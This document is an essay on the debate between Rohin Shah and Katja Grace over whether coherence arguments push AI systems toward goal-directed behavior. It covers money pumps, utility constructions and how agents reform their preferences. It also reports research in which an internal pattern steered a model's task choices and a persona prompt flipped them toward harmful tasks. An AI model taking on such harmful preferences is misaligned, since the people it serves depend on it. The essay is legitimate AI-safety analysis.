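# Katja Grace's argument that coherence pressures push AI toward goal-directed behavior

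## The twitching robot and the dispute over coherence arguments

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose. They show that an agent with inconsistent preferences and beliefs will, in some situation, do worse by its own standards than it could have. Some writers on AI safety have inferred that very capable AI systems will pursue goals and will therefore be dangerous. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed this inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She granted that the arguments cannot prove that AI will have goals, but held that they point to a real pressure on AI systems, and that this pressure probably makes them more goal-directed.

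"Goal-directed" has a loose meaning in this dispute, and Shah left it loose on purpose. A goal-directed system steers toward certain outcomes across many situations, for instance by gathering resources that would help it achieve them.

### Fruit at a cent a swap

An agent maximizes expected utility when it gives every outcome a consistent number, called the outcome's utility, and always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. It picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes *o*, where U(o) is the utility of *o* and P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 3 to an apple, 2 to a pear and 1 to a quince. It can have either a pear for certain or a ticket with a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of a quince. The ticket's expected utility is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, which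 is higher than the pear's 2, so the agent takes the ticket. An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs are consistent enough that it can be accurately described as maximizing expected utility.

Some preferences can't be described this way. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page by Grace for AI Impacts, gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

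Suppose the agent has an apple and a dollar, and is willing to pay one cent for any swap it likes. A trader offers a quince for the apple and a cent. The agent prefers quinces to apples, so it agrees, and has 99 cents left. The trader then offers a pear for the quince and another cent, and after that an apple for the pear and a third cent. The agent agrees both times, so it has an apple again, but only 97 cents. The trader can repeat these three trades, and after 33 rounds the agent has its apple and one cent.

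This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with what it started with and less money. The agent is worse off by its own standards, because it wants fruit and could have spent the money on fruit. The trader couldn't do this to the agent that rates the fruits at 3, 2 and 1. That agent might pay to trade a quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, but then it would stop.

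Circular preferences are only the simplest kind of incoherence. The best-known result in the area, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, is that any agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. One of these conditions, transitivity, rules out the fruit circle. Coherence arguments supply a motive for meeting the conditions by identifying a loss that comes with each way of breaking them.

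The coherence arguments may not be secure, because the loss arises only in some situations. An agent with circular tastes in fruit, for example, may never meet the trader. In a footnote to her AI Impacts post, Grace also says she has not yet seen watertight versions of the arguments. She assumes they work because she and Shah disagree about what would follow if they did.

### From coherence to danger

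Grace reconstructs the older argument, the one she takes Shah to be attacking, without endorsing it. It has five steps.

1. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give outcomes consistent numbers and maximize expected utility. If it does not, then in some situations it will make choices that are strictly worse by its own standards than those of some other strategy it could have followed.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards. The process that produced it, its own efforts and the competition it faces all favor good choices.
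3. So advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility. It will become more coherent until further repairs cost more than they are worth.
4. Maximizing expected utility is much the same as being goal-directed, the goal being whatever the agent has given higher utility.
5. Highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous. They will probably be better than people at getting what they aim for, so any mismatch between their aims and ours is a serious risk.

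The third step requires only that people cannot anticipate the machine's remaining inconsistencies, not that it has none. Shah gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that if humans could notice a failure of coherence in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too. The agent might leave a flaw alone because fixing it was not worth the trouble, but then people should not be able to exploit it.

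A footnote in the AI Impacts post also raises a puzzle about whether coherence comes in degrees, as the step assumes. Just as any statement can be derived from a single contradiction, an agent with a single inconsistency in its preferences could in principle justify any price for any bundle of goods. By that reasoning, all incoherent agents are equally incoherent, and none becomes more coherent until it loses its last inconsistency. Grace doubts that this would predict the behavior of real creatures very well, which seems right, since a person with inconsistent preferences about lottery tickets does not go on to buy bread at random prices.

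Shah's attack falls on the fourth step.

### A score that fits any robot

A robot that lies on the floor and twitches, gathering nothing and going nowhere, is not goal-directed by any ordinary standard. Shah shows that it still maximizes expected utility. He proves this by showing how to write down the utility function.

The recipe needs two terms. A history, *h*, is everything that has happened so far, including the robot's own actions. A policy is a complete rule for what the robot does after each possible history. Given the robot's policy, define

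U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot collects this score at every step, and its total is the sum. Two steps are enough to see the effect. Suppose that at each step the robot can twitch left or right, and that its policy is to twitch left first and then right, whatever the first twitch was. The function U gives a point for going left at the first step and a point for going right at the second. There are four ways things could go:

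| First twitch | Second twitch | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot goes left and then right, and no other sequence scores as high, so it maximizes U. Since nothing in the example is uncertain, it also maximizes expected U.

The same construction works for any machine whose policy is known, not just the twitching robot. If ones and zeros are assigned in the same way, a chess program or a robot that falls to pieces at the second step is also a perfect maximizer of its own utility function. Shah did not present the construction as new, and pointed to an earlier paper that contains it.

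The recipe needs a technical fix where a run can end early. For example, a machine's policy might be to switch itself off at the first step, but to twitch left forever if it somehow failed to do so. Switching off earns one point and ends the run. Staying on earns nothing at the first step but a point for every twitch after that, so the machine would score better by breaking its own policy. Giving the machine zero at every step after its first departure from the policy fixes this. With that change, or in a setting where runs never end, the recipe works for any policy.

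Everything here depends on what the utility function is about. U assigns its points to actions taken after particular histories, so it expresses preferences over histories: preferences about whole sequences of events and actions. Suppose instead that the robot could care only about the state the world ends up in, and that twitches leave no trace. All four rows of the table then end in the same state, with a robot lying on a floor. A utility function over final states must give all four the same number, and it can no longer single out left-then-right as the best thing to do. (It can still excuse the robot, in a cheap way. An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes maximizes expected utility whatever it does.)

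The same move can make the fruit trader's victim coherent. If the victim cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, and prefers more money to less, then an apple and 97 cents is worse than an apple and a dollar. But if it can also care about histories, it might enjoy swapping an apple for a quince, a quince for a pear and a pear for an apple, and think three cents a fair price. Grace, setting out Shah's case, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The airline could claim to have money-pumped the traveler, but the traveler wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home.

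It seems fair to allow preferences of this kind, because sensible people have them. A hiker who wants to climb a mountain will not accept a helicopter ride to the summit as a substitute, although both end with the hiker at the top. Shah argues that utility functions over momentary states of the world cannot capture everything we are interested in, and that nobody has a reason to assume at the outset that an AI system would have one. Someone may well find such a reason in how people build AI or what they want from it, but it would be an extra premise that the coherence arguments do not supply.

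### What Shah concluded

Shah's post argues only against the claim that we can infer that an agent is goal-directed simply from knowing it is intelligent. He separates this from the claim that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. Every agent, including the twitching robot, maximizes the expectation of some utility function, so it is true that a superintelligent AI will look like an expected utility maximizer, but this does not rule out any behavior.

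An obvious objection is that the robot is stupid, while the worry was always about intelligent machines. Shah replies that a machine could understand very well how the world will develop and how to change its course, without this affecting what it does. He fully agrees that no one would build such a machine. But that is a fact about people, so anyone who relies on it is no longer arguing from intelligence and coherence alone.

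Shah applies the same test to the common warning that a superintelligent maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function would cause catastrophe. A function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The catastrophes people have in mind come from functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether humans care that their experiences reflect reality, and such functions already describe goals.

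Much of the case for worry survives this. If engineers gave a system an explicit utility function to maximize, Shah would expect goal-directed behavior most of the time, because a function someone can write down has to be fairly simple. In a companion piece, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he calls it quite likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default, for reasons of economic efficiency. But he argues that this is "not set in stone", whereas it would be if it followed from the mathematics. Engineers could look for useful designs that lack goals, and no theorem shows that the search must fail.

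Reviewers of the post disputed whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer whose essays did much to spread coherence arguments, had ever held the view the post criticizes. One reviewer read him as claiming only that an agent that already has goals must maximize expected utility.

### Grace's reply

Grace published her answer on the website of AI Impacts, a research group, on 25 March 2021, and it appeared a day later on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place. She labeled it her current view and warned that she had not read everything on the subject. She summarizes Shah fairly and sees that the disagreement is about more than the word "goal-directed". Many kinds of conceivable behavior pose no dire risk to humanity, so if "goal-directed" covers every possible behavior, learning that an AI is goal-directed gives no cause for alarm.

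Grace objected that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, when the question is what is probable, and that behavior that looks coherent can come from conflicting internal preferences. Shah replied in the comments that she had misunderstood which claim he was arguing against. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, thought the title of the 2018 post was partly responsible, since "imply" often means "make likely" in everyday speech. He suggested "entail", which is now in the post's title.

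LessWrong's moderators curated Grace's post, highlighting it for readers, and Ben Pace, who wrote the notice, called it "a valuable step in this conversation". In 2023, during the site's annual review of older posts, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he thought it was "the best current thing to link to" on coherence arguments in AI alignment. He complained that he still saw lots of people either stretching those arguments too far or dismissing them completely.

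## An assistant that buys a gym membership and the pressure to fix its preferences

Shah's recipe shows that a coherent agent could do anything. Grace accepts this but thinks it settles little, because people who worry about AI want to know what it will probably do. Learning that an agent is coherent doesn't rule out any behavior, but it may still make some behaviors far more likely than others.

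A die weighted to land on six half the time works the same way. It can still land on any face, so knowing about the weight does not rule out any sequence of rolls. But in sixty rolls it will show about thirty sixes, compared with about ten for a fair die, and a gambler who knows that should bet accordingly.

Shah largely agreed with this in a comment on Grace's post. He meant his argument to limit the reasons people could give for expecting goal-directed systems, and did not think it should, by itself, much change anyone's estimate of how likely people are to build them. Someone whose only reason for being 99% sure was the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem should become less sure, but he doubted that people actually reasoned that way.

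Grace recognizes that the appeal to probability is not enough. A die's weighting matters to a gambler because some dice are weighted and others aren't. If Shah's recipe makes every agent coherent, no agent can become more coherent, and the coherence arguments put no pressure on anything. She replies that the recipe only lets an observer describe an agent's behavior as coherent. Whether the agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, and on whether its behavior fits them. If these conflict, the agent is under pressure to change, however sensible it looks from outside.

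### How an argument could change a machine

A theorem cannot change anybody's preferences. Coherence arguments will not, as Grace puts it, "fly in from the platonic realm" and reform irrational creatures. But the losses they describe give someone a reason to act, and she sees three main ways this could make agents more coherent:

1. The agent reforms its own conflicting preferences.
2. The people who design the agent, or a selection process that favors success, make it more coherent.
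3. Coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones.

Nobody involved needs to have heard of coherence arguments, because a company that loses money on a faulty product will repair it anyway. Grace develops only the case of an agent that reforms itself. She expects the other two cases to be similar but says she has not thought them through.

The AI Impacts summary page lists what an agent would need to reform its own preferences. The agent must detect the inconsistency, which could be hard if it lies in the logical relations among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to act on. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent and be able to change its preferences.

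An agent wouldn't obviously treat the loss as a reason to change. The fruit trader's victim approved of every swap it made, so it could reason that three good swaps make a good package and conclude that paying three cents to get its own apple back was a fine idea. Grace says in a footnote that she isn't sure a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, or that there is a right way for it to do so. She assumes the coherence arguments imply this because people commonly think they do, and she guesses that in practice such creatures often do want to reform.

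### Six dollars for evenings only

Grace's main example is Assistant-Bot, an AI system that shops for a user. It makes three decisions in a row about a gym.

| Decision | What the user has afterward | Price per week |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a membership | The gym at any time of day | $5 |
| Accepts an upgrade | The gym at any time, plus morning classes | $7 |
| Accepts an "off-time" discount of $1 | The gym in the evenings only | $6 |

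The user now pays $6 a week for a gym membership that doesn't let them in until evening, although the assistant had already found a less restrictive one for $5. The difference adds up to $52 a year.

The assistant's mistake is in how it values mornings. When it pays $2 for the upgrade, it treats the morning classes as worth at least $2 a week. When it accepts the discount, it gives up those classes and all other use of the gym before evening for $1. If the classes are worth *m* dollars a week and the other daytime use is worth *d*, the upgrade makes sense only if *m* is at least 2, and the discount only if *m* + *d* is at most 1. Both can be true only if *d* is −1 or lower, which means the user would pay at least $1 a week to be kept out of the gym at other times before evening.

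An assistant that valued mornings consistently would have stopped earlier. If it thought the classes were worth $3, it would have taken the upgrade and refused the discount, and the user would have classes for $7. If it thought they were worth 50 cents, it would have refused the upgrade and stayed at $5. As long as daytime access does no harm, no single value for mornings leads to the $6 deal.

An observer with only the receipts could still explain the purchases as coherent. Assistant-Bot might prefer that exact sequence of actions to all others, or enjoy talking to the gym's sales bot, or like agreeing to things. (Another of Grace's suggestions, a taste for prices whose prime factors have a larger sum, fails at the last step. The sum for 7 is 7, but for 6 it is only 2 + 3 = 5. The other explanations are enough for her purposes.)

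Suppose none of these is what happens inside the machine. Assistant-Bot wants the user to have a gym membership, to have a better one, and to have money, but it weighs these wishes differently from one comparison to the next. Its way of choosing then gives away money for nothing, and since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its choices come from its preferences, so the natural way to change its choices is to make those preferences more consistent. Doing so may or may not also make the assistant more goal-directed.

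An assistant that liked agreeing to things would have produced the same receipts, but it would have no reason to fix its preferences, because it would have gotten what it wanted three times.

### Two parked cars

Grace makes the same point about Shah's twitching creature, which she names Alex. Shah's recipe supplies a utility function that Alex maximizes perfectly. But suppose Alex also has real preferences and beliefs, and twitches because several urges pull it toward different outcomes. If Alex can notice and resolve the conflict, it will, and its behavior will change. A creature that really wanted that exact series of twitches would keep twitching, though the two might look identical until Alex changed. Shah's recipe fits both creatures before and after the change, so it doesn't help predict which one will change.

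The argument's weak point is that it assumes Alex has preferences apart from its behavior. People often define preferences by behavior, so that preferring tea to coffee just means choosing tea when both are available. On that definition, Alex has no separate preferences for its twitching to conflict with.

Grace uses an example about groups to show that the distinction makes sense. Two couples are sitting in cars parked in their driveways. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. Neither car is moving, but anyone who knew about the quarrel would make different predictions about the two couples. The contented couple will probably stay where they are, while the other couple will, with luck, settle their argument and drive off.

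This does show that identical behavior can hide a conflict, and that knowing about the conflict helps predict what happens next. Commenting on Grace's post, Gordon Seidoh Worley concluded that people who model AI systems as black boxes will keep getting surprises they could have avoided. Two systems may seem to share a utility function until they act differently in a new situation.

But the example is much easier to accept because each car holds two people, each with an ordinary wish that someone could ask about. It is much harder to say what would take the place of the two partners inside a single agent. Grace answers that some physical mechanism produces the agent's behavior, and that parts of such a mechanism can conflict in a way that motivates change. She adds that humans find conflicts among their own preferences and try to resolve them. That is good evidence that the distinction applies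 to humans, but weaker evidence that it applies to machines, which may work very differently.

### Health points

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whom Grace cites as agreeing with Shah, raised this difficulty in the highest-rated comment on her post. He thought she was strengthening the wrong part of the argument. The original argument used expected utility maximization to explain what it means to be goal-directed, but Shah showed that every agent maximizes some utility function if we define that function purely by the agent's behavior. Ngo thought the argument still needed to explain what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer, and that better reasons to think advanced AI will probably be one do not explain this.

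Grace offers an alternative to the behavioral definition by appealing to an agent's internal features, but Ngo complains that she never says what those features are or points to anyone who does. In a footnote, she wonders whether "preferences" is the right word for an incoherent agent's motives, and suggests thinking of separate rules such as "given X and Y, choose X". She tentatively suggests that something inside a creature is a preference if it regularly leads the creature to act in favor of some outcomes over others in many different circumstances. Ngo sympathizes, because he thinks cognitive science is not yet advanced enough to do better. But he thinks she is back to inferring preferences from behavior, so Shah's criticism applies again.

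Grace had also claimed in the comments that anything that weakly has goals, meaning it is drawn toward some outcomes at least sometimes, has reason to become an expected utility maximizer. Without calling this claim false, Ngo wrote, "I just don't know what it means," and said he didn't think anyone else did either.

Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game. A character loses health points with each injury and dies when none are left. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that it is always better to have more. Real people also die if they take too much damage, so it may seem that they must have something like health points. If a critic objects that this merely redescribes dying, a defender can reply, in Ngo's parody of the footnote, that health points are also an internal feature, the tendency to die in a range of circumstances.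 Health points clearly have something to do with health, but nobody would think doctors could learn what health is from the theorems. Ngo thinks that talk of expected utility likewise hides how confused we are about goals and makes arguments about AI look stronger than they are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, liked the analogy but used it to make the opposite point. He imagined a proof that a rational doctor deciding which patients to treat first, or a group deciding which member should do a dangerous job, would do best to use health points. Everyone has some number of points, people very probably die at zero, and similar injuries remove similar numbers of points, so anybody shot in the thigh loses five. Kokotajlo thought this would be a huge advance in understanding health and risk. Someone could correctly object that the proof took the ordinary idea of "damage" for granted, and he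 thought the objection would be worth following up but would not take away much from the achievement.

Ngo agreed that such a system would be great for helping doctors set priorities, and compared it to the use of utilities in economics. He expected trouble if doctors also used it to treat patients or design prostheses. An engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing from that aim about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways. Ngo argued that to understand goals, we need to understand the concepts, instincts and desires that make them up. He thought people who use utilities to reason about how to design advanced AI make the same mistake as the engineer.

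Another commenter, Adam Shimi, hoped to rescue utility functions by allowing only those that fit reasonable assumptions about how an agent thinks. Ngo replied that matching internal concepts to mathematical formalisms had been the main goal of symbolic AI, the older attempt to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, and that it had failed badly. He admitted that the comparison was loose.

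Kokotajlo and Ngo disagree less than they may seem to, since both think a simple number can be useful for choosing among options even if it provides little information about the underlying mechanism. This is a problem for Grace because her reply to Shah depends on the mechanism. She did not answer Ngo in the thread.

### Behavior as evidence

Ngo moves too quickly from the point that we must learn about preferences from behavior to the conclusion that Shah's criticism still applies. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, warn against confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an assistant's purchases could be the only evidence of its preferences without being those preferences. Shah's utility function would then be one of many hypotheses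 about the assistant, and fitting the purchases would not make it true.

Further tests could help choose among the hypotheses. Someone could offer Assistant-Bot a direct choice between the $5 membership and the evenings-only one at $6. If it takes the $5 one, that choice conflicts with how it spent the user's money before. Someone could also offer it a $20 towel service, which it will accept if it just likes agreeing to things.

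Shah's recipe can still produce a function that fits every answer, however long the testing goes on. To reject that function, the testers have to assume that the assistant cares about ordinary things like money and gym hours. In a comment on Grace's post, Shah agreed that the coherence argument "goes through fine" for an agent that cares about things, provided we expect those things to be simple. He added that anyone who starts there has already assumed goal-directedness.

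Dietrich and List also say that scientists may believe in something they can't observe directly when their best-confirmed theory of the subject requires it. Everyday psychology gives us a rough theory of this kind for people. Ngo's strongest point is that we lack one for AI systems. Researchers who study the preferences of language models often work without such a theory. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, which is close to the definition in Grace's footnote.

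According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers can directly read the scores a language model uses to pick its next word, whereas economists studying people have to infer such scores from choices. The scores reveal only a little about what causes the model's behavior, since a fixed rule turns them into the probability of each choice.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to complete, over many pairs, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then found a pattern in the models' internal activity that predicted these utilities. On held-out tasks, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the measured utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. By strengthening the pattern on one task and weakening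 it on the other, they could move the chance of Gemma choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. They found no comparable effect in Qwen.

So at least one model contains something that predicts its choices, helps cause them, and is distinct from them. This is roughly what Grace needed and could not point to in 2021. It does not yet show a conflict, because Gilg and colleagues began by fitting a single number to each task, and single numbers always form a consistent ranking. If a model had circular preferences, its tasks would still get numbers, and the circularity would show up only as error. Gilg and colleagues also do not claim to have found the only such pattern, and what it favors changes with the character the model is playing. When they prompted Gemma to play an evil character, the pattern went from favoring harmless tasks to favoring harmful ones.

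Even without a better definition of "preference", Grace's argument works where the conflict is plain, as with a quarreling couple or a machine whose makers know that it weighs money differently from one choice to the next. It also shows that an agent can have conflicting preferences even if some utility function fits its behavior. But we can't use the argument to determine which AI systems have the right kind of preferences, or how badly those preferences conflict, so it can't establish that the pressure acts on AI systems in general.

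The owner of the gym membership wants to use a gym and save money, so they don't need a definition to see that paying $6 for evening access is worse than paying $5 for all-day access. They will want the assistant fixed whether it has conflicting preferences, likes saying yes, or has no preferences at all. But the AI Impacts page notes that such a person may not care about coherence itself. They want an assistant whose choices match their own preferences, so it will become more coherent only to the extent that those preferences are coherent.

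## A trader who repairs inconsistent prices, and where the repair leads

An agent can repair its preferences without becoming goal-directed. Shah's twitching robot is coherent, so in principle an agent could fix itself by turning into something like it. Grace thinks this would rarely happen, and one of her examples is a creature that trades colored balls.

The creature is indifferent about whether to buy a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Suppose it will also sell a red ball at any price in that range. A trader sells it a red ball for fifteen blue balls, then buys the red ball back for ten. The creature now has five fewer blue balls and no additional red ball. If it starts with 60 blue balls, it can make ten of these round trips, which leave it with 10.

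Suppose the creature settles on a price of twelve, so that it never buys a red ball for more than twelve or sells one for less. The trader can still sell it a red ball for twelve and buy it back for twelve, but makes no profit. The most the creature can lose on a round trip is its highest buying price minus its lowest selling price, which was 15 − 10 = 5 and is now 12 − 12 = 0. Even a partial repair helps, since a creature that narrowed its range to between eleven and thirteen could lose at most two.

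A price of ten, fifteen or a thousand would stop the loss just as well as twelve. The creature could also become coherent by wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls, or by giving up on balls and wanting to ride a dolphin. Grace guesses that it will end up close to where it started, with a price like twelve.

Grace contrasts this creature with one that values red balls at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. A trader could sell it a red ball for fifteen on Tuesday and buy the ball back for ten on Wednesday, and the creature would lose the same five blue balls. But it would have had a red ball on a Tuesday, just as the traveler had some time in Paris, so it has no inconsistency to repair.

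### Four guesses about reform

Grace offers four hypotheses about what happens when agents become more coherent. She calls them "initially plausible" and says the topic is too big for her to investigate properly.

1. A reformed agent usually resembles its old self, but is less conflicted.
2. More coherent strategies waste less. Waste gets in the way of pursuing goals, so more coherent strategies are more forcefully goal-directed on average.
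3. Becoming more coherent therefore generally makes an agent more goal-directed.
4. Reform rarely produces anything like the twitching robot.

For the second hypothesis, Grace imagines two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. If one wants to go north and the other east, and they swap every hour while driving at 60 miles an hour, after four hours they are 120 miles north and 120 miles east of their start, about 170 miles away in a straight line. Either of them alone would have gone 240 miles. Grace also describes a company that cycles through three chief executives and tries to expand into textiles one week, then cuts everything outside its main business the next.

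The third hypothesis does not follow from the second alone. Coherent agents could be more goal-directed on average even if reform gave each agent random new desires, in which case a particular agent might become less goal-directed. For example, a creature that wanted red balls inconsistently might get less done if reform left it wanting to ride a dolphin, in a world with lots of balls and no dolphins within reach. Grace needs the first hypothesis to exclude such cases. If reform instead leaves the creature valuing each red ball at twelve blue ones, it is nearly the same creature as before but wastes less.

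Grace thinks few starting points would lead to the twitching robot. AI systems that have anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, so she expects reform to make them more consistent and shrewder about getting them.

A coherent agent doesn't have to be single-minded. A_Raybould, a commenter on Grace's post, pointed out that people pursue several goals at once and often accept less than the maximum of each. The commenter also noted that obsession and addiction, which are very strongly directed, have not become dominant among intelligent animals. Grace's hypotheses are compatible with this, since the creature that settles on twelve still wants both red and blue balls.

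The argument depends mostly on the first hypothesis. As Grace says, whether that hypothesis holds depends on how an agent notices conflicts and what it does about them.

### An apple worth one dollar and two dollars

In mid-2021, a few months after her reply to Shah, Grace returned to her doubt about whether an incoherent creature should want to reform. Suppose a creature thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. It starts with four apples and no money, sells two apples for $1 each, and then buys one for $2, which leaves it with three apples. In each trade it swapped things it considers equally valuable, so it seems to follow that three apples are as good as four.

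The trades also work in reverse. The creature can sell one of its three apples for $2 and buy two more for $1 each, and it has four again. By repeating these trades, it can show that any number of apples is as good as any other. The inconsistency spreads to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2, it is worth one apple and also worth two.

A creature that values everything equally has no reason to mind losing an apple. Grace concluded that it could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. It seemed to her that people become more coherent over time, and she wanted an explanation that would also work for AI minds unlike ours. She was not sure that a single inconsistency always spreads to everything. One commenter suggested that it might stay in one area if the creature refused to trade things in that area for things outside it, much as people refuse to trade sacred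 values for ordinary ones.

Steve Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI that works like the human brain, replied with an example about plates. Someone has won a prize and can choose among three sets:

- five lovely plates
- five lovely plates and ten ugly ones
- five plates that are just OK

Given the five lovely plates or the fifteen plates, some people would take the fifteen, because the ugly ones might come in handy as spares. Given the fifteen plates or the five OK ones, they would take the OK ones, because the average quality is higher. For the same reason, they would take the five lovely plates over the OK ones, so their preferences are circular. Byrnes adapted the example from a similar case in psychology and knew of nobody who had run this exact experiment. His explanation is that people can't hold a whole outcome in mind at once, so each comparison draws their attention to something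 different.

If a trader charged 25 cents for each swap, Byrnes thinks the winner would quickly notice the loss by comparing "three steps ago versus now". The comparison is easy because after three swaps the winner has the same plates and 75 cents less.

The apple creature could do the same. It went from four apples to three and has no more money than before. It can prefer four apples to three without knowing what an apple is worth in dollars, and would conclude that they are equally good only if it trusted a chain of trades more than the direct comparison. It could also gain apples by using its two prices, if someone let it sell at $2 and buy at $1. But a creature that valued apples at $1.50 would accept those trades too, and would refuse the ones that lose apples. So coherence does prevail, provided the creature remembers what it used to have and trusts the direct comparison.

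Byrnes expects intelligent machines to have circular preferences at first, and assumes they will remove these as they learn, as smart people tend to. He thinks people get into the habit of looking for conflicting preferences because resolving a conflict helps them satisfy all their preferences at once. That seems plausible for people, but it is an assumption about how machines will work, and Byrnes allows that their remaining circular preferences might just become harder to notice.

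Makers and rivals can put pressure on the creature even if it doesn't agree that it is doing badly. A company that built it to collect apples can count the apples and correct the creature's prices. A rival with one consistent price can keep taking apples until the creature has none, without judging how well the creature is doing. *Agency and Coherence* describes incoherent agents as pools of resources for coherent ones to exploit. So the case for pressure from makers and rivals is stronger here than the case for self-reform. But rivals only put pressure on preferences about things they can take.

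There is a firmer result about beliefs. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarizes the philosopher Julia Staffel's argument that if someone's degrees of belief are incoherent, some adjustment toward coherence is always certain to make them both more accurate and less vulnerable to bets that lose money whatever happens. Konek thinks her strategy needs a small tweak. Adjusting preferences can't make them more accurate in the same way, because no fact makes a red ball worth twelve blue ones. Staffel's result also shows only that some adjustment will help, and an agent that changes one preference at a time might make a different adjustment.

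### A repair that leaves the circle in place

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. It includes an example of a creature that tries to repair its inconsistent preferences and fails. The creature prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it changes the value of oranges to match pears. Grace writes that the result is "exactly as incoherent" as before.

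We can check this by working out how much a trader could earn. As *Money pumping* explains, a circle of trades is a money pump if the agent thinks even one of them is an improvement, because the trader can charge for that one. Suppose the creature pays a cent for any swap it prefers and makes the other swaps for free. Before the repair, it valued bananas and oranges equally. The trader's earnings depend on whether the repair changes the value of bananas along with that of oranges.

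| Swap | Before the repair | After, if bananas change too | After, if only oranges change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple for pear | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Pear for orange | 1 cent | free | free |
| Orange for banana | free | free | 1 cent |
| Banana for apple | 1 cent | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Total | 3 cents | 2 cents | 3 cents |

If bananas stay equal to oranges, the trader earns two cents a round instead of three, so the creature is still incoherent but loses less. If only oranges change, they drop below bananas, and the trader can charge for that swap instead. Grace's "exactly" is too strong for the first case but right for the second. She suspects that moves like this are rarer than ones that help, but says she doesn't know.

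The creature could fix its preferences with one good repair. If it started preferring apples to pears, it could give apples a value of 3, bananas and oranges 2, and pears 1, and the trader would have nothing to exploit. But it might instead keep becoming indifferent between fruits. Starting from the version that loses two cents a round, it could become indifferent between pears and apples, which would cut its loss to one cent, and then between apples and bananas, which would cut it to zero. Each change looks like progress because it reduces the loss. At the end, the creature is coherent and does not care which fruit it has.

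This is a problem for Grace's third hypothesis. A creature that declares ties wastes less and less, but has fewer and fewer preferences to act on. If it instead reverses one preference, it keeps a ranking and can pursue the fruit at the top. Both resulting creatures are coherent and resemble what they were before, so we can't tell from the first hypothesis which to expect.

### Stopping the loss without becoming coherent

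An agent might also stop a particular loss without changing its preferences. The commenter romeostevensit suggested on Grace's post that a creature facing a narrow money pump "might just install a cheap hack", which would relieve the pressure on it. The ball creature, for example, could refuse to sell a red ball back to the trader who sold it. This would defeat the trader, and the creature would lose almost nothing by it. But the creature would still accept any price from ten to fifteen, and two traders working together could take the same five blue balls.

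Whether a patch like this is good enough depends on how many different money pumps the agent meets. MichaelStJules, commenting on a later post about coherence arguments, asked who would try to money-pump a superintelligence. He suggested financial markets, but doubted that an AI would have to extend what it learned there to all its preferences. He also noted that repairs have a downside, because the agent must give up some of its rankings. The fruit creature, for example, can't keep all four of its preferences.

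In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) argue that looking ahead doesn't reliably protect an agent with circular preferences. It might seem to be a more general patch, since an agent that can see where a series of trades leads could refuse the first one. Philosophers already knew of a money pump that works on agents who plan backward from their last choice, but critics could object that it assumes such an agent would keep trusting its own future rationality after acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz give a version that avoids this objection.

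The most serious challenge of this kind comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid all dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

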